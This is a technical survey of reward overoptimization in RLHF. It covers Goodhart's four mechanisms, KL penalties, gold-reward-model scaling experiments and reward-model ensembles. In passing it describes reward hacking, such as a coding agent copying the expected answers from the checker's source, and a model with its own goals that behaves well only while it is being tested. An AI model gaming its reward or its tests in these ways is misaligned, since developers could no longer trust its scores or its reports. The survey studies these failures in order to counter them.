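# Which countermeasures to reward overoptimization work against which Goodhart mechanisms

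## How optimizing a proxy reward goes wrong

Developers of AI systems seldom have a direct measure of what they want a system to do. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a faithful summary, so developers train the system on a stand-in, called the proxy reward, such as a score from a learned model of human judgment or the share of a test suite that a program passes. What they actually want is called the true reward. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. In machine learning, the law appears as overoptimization, in which training past some point continues to raise the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

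Optimizing a proxy reward can go wrong for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. The reasons are easier to tell apart if you know roughly how developers build the proxy and how training optimizes for it.

### From human comparisons to a score

The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turned language models from text predictors into assistants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides it into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on human-written demonstrations. They then show annotators pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which one each annotator prefers, because comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. In one example, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another names Cyril Ramaphosa,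 as of its last update, and advises checking a recent source, and the annotator prefers that answer. Finally, developers train the model to increase a score learned from many such choices.

The score comes from a reward model. To make one, developers typically take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and add a "head" that returns a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, links these numbers to the annotators' choices. It gives the probability that people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ as

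$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A response whose reward is 1 higher than another's has a predicted 73 percent chance of winning the comparison, and one whose reward is 2 higher has an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change them, and a score of 3 has no meaning without another score to compare it to.

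Errors enter at every step. Annotators disagree and make mistakes, and the number of comparisons is limited. The responses in the data come from particular models, so the reward model must extrapolate to other kinds of responses. It also rewards any trait that tends to accompany good answers in the sample, whether or not that trait made them good.

Proxies other than human feedback also have gaps. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares human feedback with AI judges and automatic checks such as unit tests. An AI judge passes its blind spots on to the model being trained. A check of only the final answer gives a sound derivation and a fabricated one the same score if both reach the same answer.

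### Training against the score

The model under training, seen as a probability distribution over responses, is the policy, $\pi$. The model it started from is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Developers could simply maximize the expected reward, but Liu and colleagues warn that the policy may then drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting:

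$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

averaged over prompts. The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio: how many times likelier the trained policy makes a response than the reference policy did. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average log of that ratio over the trained policy's own responses. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of a nat in units of reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, describes the loop in its usual form: the policy samples responses, the reward model scores them, the reference model supplies the penalty, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization)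 updates the policy in limited steps.

A policy that doubles the probability of half the responses and drops the rest has a KL divergence of $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats, from the reference policy. Suppose instead that one response's probability rises from one in a million under the reference policy to one in a hundred. Its density ratio is 10,000, but it adds only 0.09 nats because it makes up 1 percent of the output. KL penalizes large ratios on rare responses only lightly, while chi-squared divergence, an alternative penalty, penalizes them much more heavily.

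The penalized objective has an exact optimum:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerators over all responses, so that the probabilities add to 1. The proof takes one line. Substituting $\pi^*$ turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

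Under this formula, a response that the reference policy could never produce keeps probability zero, whatever its reward. Between two responses that it could produce, a reward lead of $\Delta$ multiplies the odds of the higher-reward one by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 1 multiplies them by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Overestimating a response's reward by 1 has the same effect, because the formula does not distinguish deserved reward from mistaken reward.

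Best-of-n sampling also optimizes the score, but without training the policy. A model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The KL divergence of the resulting distribution from the original model is $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, or about 6 nats for a thousand samples and 10 for 60,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to place best-of-n and reinforcement learning on a common scale. They cautioned against reading too much into the scale, since reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence for the same gain. Changes in wording that have nothing to do with reward also increase the divergence.

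### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) mostly defines and subdivides four mechanisms that Scott Garrabrant had listed in an earlier post. It considers the general case of a "regulator" that cannot observe a goal $G$ and so selects on a metric $M$. Most of the remedies come from Garrabrant's post, and *Embedded Agency*, a later work by Garrabrant and Abram Demski, added some more.

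**Regressional Goodhart** comes from noise in the metric. If the metric equals the goal plus random error, choosing a high score also selects for positive error, so the true value tends to be lower than the score. A reward model trained on a few thousand comparisons will overrate some responses by chance, and best-of-n sampling returns those responses disproportionately often. Garrabrant recommended finding a proxy more closely correlated with the goal and, failing that, still choosing the highest score. A second proxy with independent errors, such as a held-out test set, can provide an unbiased estimate of the result.

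**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimization reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the link between metric and goal, and the link does not hold there. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training data. The reward model then learns to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after the extra words have stopped helping. In other experiments, they had seen optimized policies write very long answers when people would have preferred a short one.

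Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two cases. In "model insufficiency", the relation between proxy and goal is the same everywhere, but the fitted model is too simple to hold beyond the data. In a "change in regime", the relation itself differs past some boundary. Garrabrant illustrates the second case with a proxy and a goal that are correlated normal variables, except that no point can fall outside a large circle around the origin. In a modest sample, a high proxy tends to go with a high goal. With enough draws, the point with the highest proxy lies at the edge of the circle where the proxy is greatest and the goal is near zero.

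The remedies here limit how strongly the proxy is optimized. Garrabrant named regularization, which includes the KL penalty, and quantilization, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes in more detail. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions whose average error is at most $c$, discards all but the top-scoring fraction $f$, and picks at random from what remains. In the worst case all the error is in that top fraction, so the expected overestimate is at most $c/f$. If $c$ is 0.05, this bound is 0.5 when keeping the top tenth and 5 when keeping the top hundredth. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because it never makes a response more than $n$ times likelier than before. *Embedded Agency* notes that it is hard to know where a trusted distribution comes from and what its $c$ is. Lowering $f$ seems to improve results only up to a point, and the improvement may end quite suddenly.

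**Causal Goodhart** arises when the proxy is correlated with the goal but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Length is an example here too. Gao and colleagues suppose that informative answers tend to be both long and good, so informativeness is the common cause of length and quality. The reward model learns to credit length, and a policy can then add length without adding information. Garrabrant wrote in his post that he had no good AI example of this kind, but learned rewards have since provided some.

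Garrabrant's post offers a test for causal Goodhart, which is whether the problem disappears when one samples cases that happen to have a high proxy value instead of intervening to produce it. Best-of-n at modest $n$ counts as sampling, since the longest of ten unmodified answers is probably long because it contains more information. Reinforcement learning changes the process that writes the answers, so it can break the link between length and information. The test is less clean in practice, because selecting among very many samples will turn up the rare answer that is long for no good reason, which is a problem of noise or extrapolation rather than causation. Garrabrant therefore recommends selecting among cases where possible, and otherwise working out the causal structure and checking that the proxy really does produce the goal before optimizing it.

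**Adversarial Goodhart**, in the original definition, requires a second agent with a different goal. The agent knows which metric the regulator uses and arranges for high scores to serve its own goal. An example would be a language model that has its own goals and behaves well for as long as its developers are testing it. Garrabrant wrote that this kind is very difficult to avoid in theory, that little was understood about how to avoid it, and suggested only two remedies. The first is to keep the metric secret, which may work against adversaries of ordinary ability. The second is to choose a proxy so simple, and optimize it so hard, that an adversary can't add anything to the winning plan. Garrabrant said this second plan was not a good one, but was the only one available.

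According to *Embedded Agency*, regressional Goodhart tends to appear first as optimization increases, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial Goodhart. A countermeasure's success against noise in a weakly optimized system is therefore poor evidence that it will work in a strongly optimized one.

### When noise is the only problem

A small calculation shows why the regressional kind stands apart. Let the true value of a response and the noise in its score be independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is their sum and has variance 2, half of it real. Gao and colleagues give the general rule. With both means at zero, it is

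$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true value} \mid \text{score}] = \text{score} \times \frac{\text{variance of true value}}{\text{variance of true value} + \text{variance of noise}}.$$

The fraction here is one half, so a score of 4 predicts a true value of 2. That is a disappointment for anyone who took the 4 at face value. But a score of 6 predicts 3, and there is no score at which the prediction turns down. Applied to best-of-n, the rule gives these averages:

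| Responses drawn | KL from the original model (nats) | Expected score of the winner | Expected true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The gap between score and true quality widens from row to row, but true quality still improves. A penalty that limited the system to ten draws would therefore reduce quality without preventing any harm. Halving every score would correct the overestimate but leave the ranking unchanged, so the system would make the same choice. Reducing the noise does help. Averaging four scorers with independent errors would cut the noise variance to a quarter, and a score of 4 would then predict a true quality of 3.2.

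So this kind of noise cannot by itself produce overoptimization. The true reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments rose and then fell, so they inferred that either some other mechanism was at work or the noise was of a different kind.

Garrabrant's advice to keep choosing the highest score depends on the shape of the noise. *Embedded Agency* gives a case where it fails, in which true values have variance 1 and the noise is either +10 or −10 with even odds. An option that scores 9 almost certainly has a true value of −1, while one that scores −8 almost certainly has a true value of 2, so the lower-scoring option is the better choice. A Bayesian estimate, which works back from the score to the likely true value, ranks the two options correctly. Heavy-tailed noise, whose extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, can cause worse failures. *On Goodhart's law, with an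 application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses a metric equal to the goal plus a discrepancy. The Goodhart effect is weak when the discrepancy is normally distributed, but when it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to including the regressional kind in the list, because a noisy but steady measure never stops being a good measure. It was imperfect before anyone optimized it and is no less accurate at high scores. The table supports this for normally distributed noise, where each extra point of score corresponds to an average gain of half a point in true value at every level. The category is still useful here because developers work to reduce noise and need to know how much this will help.

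### What counts as an adversary

PPO is hardly an adversary under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, because it has no goal apart from the reward it maximizes. When it finds a nonsensical response with a high score, its search has left the region where the score was valid, which is extremal Goodhart. Gao and colleagues took roughly this view. They reserved "adversarial" for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy, and judged their 2022 models too weak to do this. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) similarly distinguishes between exploitation that emerges from optimization and exploitation that adversarial inputs elicit.

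Much of the literature uses "adversarial" more broadly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes a learning system as having an "adversarial relationship with its reward function". *Reward Under Attack* (2026) ranks reinforcement learning as the strongest of three levels of adversarial pressure on a reward model. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) applies the word to any optimizer that actively exploits the gap between proxy and goal, such as a coding agent that reads the source of the program checking its work and copies out the expected answers. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) trains a policy to find responses that a reward model overrates, and calls those responses both adversarial and out-of-distribution.

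The original definitions separate adversarial Goodhart from ordinary proxy optimization less clearly than they seem to. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial subtypes is the "non-causal cobra effect", in which a regulator adds its metric to an agent's goal and the agent's own selection pressure then produces extremal failures. This is a fair description of reinforcement learning on a proxy reward if the agent had no goal to begin with. *Embedded Agency* also argues that a search through a large enough space is bound to find some adversarial strategies.

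From here on, adversarial Goodhart, or exploitation, means broadly that an optimizer or an agent seeks out flaws in the proxy. The narrow case, an agent with a goal of its own, needs separate mention because such an agent could wait until testing is over to exploit a flaw, whereas a flaw that training exploits shows up in the training samples, where someone can look for it. The broad sense overlaps with extremal Goodhart, since an exploit may lie far outside the data. But an exploit may also lie close to the reference policy, and then limiting how far the trained policy moves from the reference does little to prevent it.

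Papers also use the labels differently. Belenky and colleagues define the regressional kind as a correlation that degrades under optimization pressure, which is nearer to what Manheim and Garrabrant meant by extremal. Wang and colleagues sort by what the policy exploits, from surface features such as verbosity, through shortcuts in reasoning and biases of the judge, to the test files themselves. Their scheme is useful for describing an incident but less useful for explaining why the score and the goal diverged. Manheim, replying to the forum post, conceded that the adversarial category was less clear than the others, and had come to think that failures among several agents are single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. One incident can therefore fit two categories, and a countermeasure may address only one of them.

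### The countermeasures

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) groups most existing defences into those that regularize optimization, those that improve the reward model and those that target known biases. A finer division follows.

- Distance penalties, such as KL and chi-squared divergence, subtract reward as the policy moves away from the reference policy.
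- Support constraints keep the policy to responses that the reference policy or the data makes sufficiently likely.
- State constraints apply the same idea to the situations an agent gets into over many steps.
- Ensembles combine the scores of several reward models, or use their disagreement as a warning of error.
- Pessimistic reward learning scores each response by a low estimate that the data still allow.
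- Adversarial training searches for responses that the reward model overrates and retrains it to rate them lower.
- Corrections for particular features take away the credit that length or formatting earns for its own sake.
- Stronger tests and graders close the loopholes in rewards that a program or a judge computes.
- Fresh comparisons, gathered on the current policy's responses, update the reward model in the region that the policy has reached.
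- Auditing looks for exploitation while training is still running, so that developers can step in.

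## The gold-reward experiments and what the KL penalty changed

To measure how a proxy reward diverges from the true reward, researchers need the true reward of a great many responses at many stages of optimization. Human labels for all of them would be very expensive, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human labelers. Their models were small by today's standards, and the exact figures are now mostly of historical interest, but the experimental design and the shape of the curves remain much more relevant.

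### A reward model in place of people

The stand-in was a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, built for OpenAI's InstructGPT project. A policy wrote two responses to the same prompt, and the one with the higher gold score counted as preferred. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 such comparisons, set a tenth aside for validation, and trained proxy reward models on the rest. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimized a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against one proxy by best-of-n or PPO, using the gold model only to score the results. They rescaled the gold scores so that the starting policy's scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

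Each label marked the response with the higher gold score as better, so the labels contained no random disagreement. The proxies' errors therefore came from limited data, limited model size and unfamiliar responses.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten responses, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of a hundred, the response with the highest proxy score described a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on single prompts are erratic like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

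### The two curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n and for reinforcement learning, these formulas fitted well:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the curve. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the price of KL in the training objective.

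With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, chosen as round numbers for illustration, the slope of the best-of-n curve is $1 - 0.4d$, which reaches zero at $d = 2.5$. The KL divergence there is 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt, and the gold score is $2.5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 1.25$. With 60,000 responses, $d$ is about 3.16 and the gold score is 1.16, so about forty times the computation produces a slightly worse answer. In general, the best-of-n peak lies at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with height $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The reinforcement learning peak lies at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ with height $\beta$ times that distance.

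The formulas also imply that stopping too early sacrifices less of the gain than stopping too late. At half the peak distance, best-of-n already achieves 75 percent of its maximum gain and reinforcement learning achieves 85 percent. At twice the peak distance, best-of-n retains none of its maximum gain and reinforcement learning retains 61 percent.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 responses, and it still fit when they checked it at 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after seeing all their data, so it didn't get the same test. It also can't be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

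Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores peaked higher and at a larger KL. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance, but above that, more data helped too. Repeating the same data four times did not change the gold score, whereas four times as many distinct comparisons raised it substantially. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

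### The penalty as early stopping

Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. In one set of runs, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength. Penalized and unpenalized policies had the same gold score at the same KL, so the penalty did not steer the policy toward better responses. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, about where stopping the unpenalized run early would have left it.

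The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so the gap between the two widened.

A KL penalty can therefore prevent the fall by keeping the policy short of the peak, but in these runs it could not raise the peak. Setting its strength well also requires a rough idea of where the peak is, which takes measurements of true reward. A penalty that is too strong prevents real gains. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reported that, past some threshold, the penalty dominated the later stages of PPO and kept the reward from growing, and that a coefficient of 0.5 could make training collapse. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) gives similar evidence from a larger experiment with the gold-model design, which trained story-writing policies with five penalty strengths. As the coefficient fell from 0.1 to 0.002,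 the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. The most heavily penalized policy had barely moved from its starting point, and the least penalized one showed no sign of overoptimization by the end of the run.

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty did no better than stopping early in one PPO setup. They had some evidence that this result was sensitive to the training settings, so it does not show that a penalty can never do better. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version. This built-in limit seemed to produce less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why.

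### Which part of the curve belongs to which mechanism

The proxy score rose roughly linearly with $d$. The gold score rose more slowly from the start, and its curve then bent downward. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference in slope to regressional Goodhart, because independent noise takes a constant share of each gain. They attribute the bend, and so most of $\beta$, to extremal Goodhart. As the proxy models grew, $\beta$ shrank, which fits this explanation because larger models should extrapolate better.

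They expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart. If the policy pads its answers and the padding neither helps nor harms, the proxy score rises while the gold score stays the same, so the slope is shallower. The curve alone doesn't distinguish the two. Padding that eventually annoys the reader would also add to the bend. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart to affect these curves, but warned that the scaling laws might break down once policies could manipulate a proxy deliberately.

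This is an interpretation of the fitted terms. No experiment removed one mechanism to see which term changed. When a reader of their forum post doubted that the effects could be separated so neatly, the reply was that part of the regressional effect can be separated cleanly and the rest is "a bit blurry". The 2023 conference version discusses only the regressional effect.

Suppose you rank a model's responses to each prompt by proxy score and average the true reward at each rank. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that the best-of-n curve cannot change direction more times than this average does as rank increases. If the average always rises with rank, the curve never falls. So if the curve rises and then falls, the proxy misranks responses, possibly rare ones, that the original model already writes.

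The split between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ also predicts how much retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons would help. Suppose developers divide training into $k$ rounds and retrain the reward model before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$. Four rounds add $1.4\,\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d$, and sixteen add twice as much. The loss reflected in $\alpha$, including the regressional part, does not change. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes later work by Wolf and others in which repeated retraining slowed overoptimization, with smaller gains each time.

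### What later experiments found

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model, in direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods, which train a policy directly on the comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with policies of up to 6.9 billion parameters and seven penalty strengths. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as KL increased, and policies with loose penalties were often at their best after a quarter of the data. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results, but a plain quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact formula.

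Overoptimization also appears with other kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from grading answers against written criteria. On medical questions unlike those in training, the proxy score climbed to 72 percent, but the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and had fallen by step 600.

More comparison data raises the peak gold reward only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the best achievable gold gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of that number. This form explained 99.2 percent of the variation and a plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent, so the experiment barely distinguishes them. Under either form, developers need about ten times the data for each further gain of similar size.

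Accuracy on a fixed test set is evidently a poor guide to how a proxy will behave under optimization. Gao and colleagues had weak evidence in 2022 that two proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization, but this idea has held up less well. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs at every size, but the direct judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, as rated by the gold model. In one run with a reasoning judge, the judge's own rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The two kinds of judge had also been trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

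### A theory of the gap

The curves of 2022 were fitted to data, without a derivation. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a paper from Apple, start instead from the exact optimum of the penalized objective. Write $\lambda$ for the price of KL. Taking logarithms of the optimum gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda} - \log Z(x).$$

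Averaged over the trained policy's responses, the left side is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Averaged over the reference policy's responses, it is $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)$. Subtracting one average from the other removes $Z$ and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \lambda\,\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)\big].$$

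The sum in brackets is called the Jeffreys divergence. For example, if a reference policy gives two responses equal probability, their rewards are 0 and 1, and $\lambda = 1$, the trained policy picks the better response 73.1 percent of the time, a gain of 0.231. The two divergences are 0.111 and 0.120, which sum to this gain. When rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}$, which is linear in $d$. This resembles the nearly straight proxy curves of 2022.

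The reward in this formula is whichever one the policy was trained on. For a policy trained on a proxy, the question is how much *true* reward it gives up compared with a policy trained on the true reward at the same $\lambda$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the proxy score minus the true reward, and $\pi_{\text{gold}}$ the policy trained on the true reward. Then

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{proxy}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{gold}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{e^{\varepsilon(x,y)/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{gold}}}\big[e^{\varepsilon/\lambda}\big]},$$

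and the true reward given up is minus the covariance, under $\pi_{\text{gold}}$, between the true reward and this ratio. An overestimate enters through an exponential, and halving $\lambda$ squares its effect. This is the sense in which Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that the gap grows exponentially with the reward error and with $1/\lambda$.

Suppose nearly all responses have a true reward of 1 and a score of 1, but one in a thousand has a true reward of 0 and a score of 2. At $\lambda = 1$, the bad response makes up 0.3 percent of the trained policy's output. It makes up 13 percent at $\lambda = 0.2$ and 96 percent at $\lambda = 0.1$. The loss of true reward grows almost exponentially at first, then levels off because the policy can't lose more than the whole reward.

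A constant error cancels out of the covariance. An error that is independent of true quality under the reference policy doesn't reduce true reward either, as long as the averages are finite, which they may not be if the errors are heavy-tailed. It only makes the policy move further from the reference for the same true gain. Losses in true reward come from overrating responses that are worse than average, which agrees with the earlier finding that well-behaved noise cannot produce a downturn by itself.

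The theory describes the exact optimum, and actual training can fall well short of it. In the paper's experiments on summarization and safety, best-of-n with up to 10,000 responses came close to the theoretical limit, while PPO, its relative GRPO, and DPO stayed far below it at every KL tested. Those experiments did not measure the gap between gold and proxy training. The paper presents its formula as an explanation of the 2022 curves, but most of the 2022 reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so the formula applies to them only by analogy. The paper also applies the formula to averages of several reward models.

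### What a gold model cannot show

A gold model is also a learned model with flaws. In the riddle example, the best of 30,000 responses called a pothole "a structural vulnerability" that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than "A sponge". If optimization finds an answer that both models score too highly, the results show an improvement.

Gao and colleagues acknowledged in the conference version that their method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. They also left out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball, a behavior to which a gold model trained on such feedback would have given a high reward.

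The 2026 story-writing experiment has the same weakness with much larger models. Its 32-billion-parameter gold model agreed with Reddit votes on 79 percent of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but that is little evidence of how well it judges stories from a heavily optimized policy. In one run with a direct judge, 94 percent of the policy's stories began with the same line at the point where the gold model rated the policy highest. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the two groups' best policies, those from the direct-judge group won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm the gold model's preference.

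Tasks with checkable answers avoid part of this problem. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) used reward models to select among up to 32 answers to benchmark questions, then scored the selections against the benchmarks' ground truth. On MBPP Plus, a set of programming problems, many reward models selected worse answers as the number of candidates grew. The test used no learned gold model, so the decline is not just a product of the synthetic design.

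## Ensembles and uncertainty penalties against estimation noise

If you train a reward model twice on the same comparisons, you get two somewhat different models, because the new output head starts from random weights and the data arrive in random order. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten models this way, and the models' scores for the same answer to a question about who created Superman varied widely. Training a policy against only one of these models would reward that model's chance errors as if they were real differences in quality. With several models, some of these errors average out and others show up as disagreement between the scores.

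### Three ways to combine scores

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three rules. Let $R_1,\dots,R_k$ be the scores that $k$ reward models give the same response. The simplest rule takes their mean:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i.$$

Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score:

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i.$$

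Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean:

$$R_{\text{penalized}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose four of five models score a response 2 and the fifth scores it −3, while all five score another response 0.8. The first response has the higher mean, 1 against 0.8. But its worst score is −3, and its variance is 4, so its penalized score is −1 with $\lambda = 0.5$. Both cautious rules choose the second response, which scores 0.8 under each.

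Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula, which defines a combined score $R_\beta$ by

$$e^{-R_\beta/\beta} = \frac{e^{-R_1/\beta} + \dots + e^{-R_k/\beta}}{k}.$$

$R_\beta$ approaches the mean score as $\beta$ grows and the minimum as $\beta$ shrinks toward zero. For normally distributed scores, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, which is the penalty rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. Hahami and colleagues set $\beta$ equal to the KL penalty coefficient, so developers need not tune $\lambda$ separately. The penalty rule can be badly wrong when scores are far from normal. For the response with scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3, the full formula at $\beta = 0.1$ gives −2.8, but the penalty rule gives −19, far below any member's score.

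All of these rules require the members' scores to share a scale, which training on comparisons does not ensure. If one member's scores lie 5 points below the others', worst-case optimization will nearly always return that member's score, and the ensemble effectively becomes a single model. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, calls centering the scores around zero a crucial step that people often overlook.

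### When a penalty can change the choice

A penalty for uncertainty helps only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose that true values have mean 0 and variance 1. Response A scores 3 with noise variance 3, and response B scores 2 with noise variance 0.25. By the rule for normal noise given earlier, the expected true values are

$$\text{A: } 3\times\frac{1}{1+3} = 0.75, \qquad \text{B: } 2\times\frac{1}{1+0.25} = 1.6.$$

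B is the better choice despite its lower score. A variance penalty also picks B once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.36. But a penalty can be too strong. With $\lambda = 1$, A's penalized score is 0, so A would lose to a noiseless response that scores 0.5, even though A's expected true value is higher.

If every response had the same noise variance, the Bayesian correction would multiply all scores by the same factor and the uncertainty penalty would subtract the same amount from each, so neither would change the ranking. In policy training, multiplying all scores by a factor below 1 has the same effect as increasing the KL penalty coefficient.

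When scores are equally noisy for all responses, the worst-case rule is worse than the mean because it removes less of the noise. With independent normal errors, the lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations too low, which does no harm because the bias is the same for every response. But the lowest score has 0.45 times the variance of a single score, while the mean has only 0.2 times.

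Unequal noise can also cause overoptimization by itself, even if it is normally distributed. Suppose half of all responses have a noise variance of 0.25 and the other half have a noise variance of 15. As the score rises, more of the responses that achieve it come from the noisy half:

| Score | Share from the noisy half | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 0.59 |
| 2 | 55% | 0.79 |
| 3 | 89% | 0.44 |
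| 4 | 99% | 0.28 |

Selecting for a score of 4 instead of 2 cuts the average true value by almost two thirds. Ranking by expected true value avoids this, because it multiplies noisy scores by 1/16 and the others by 4/5.

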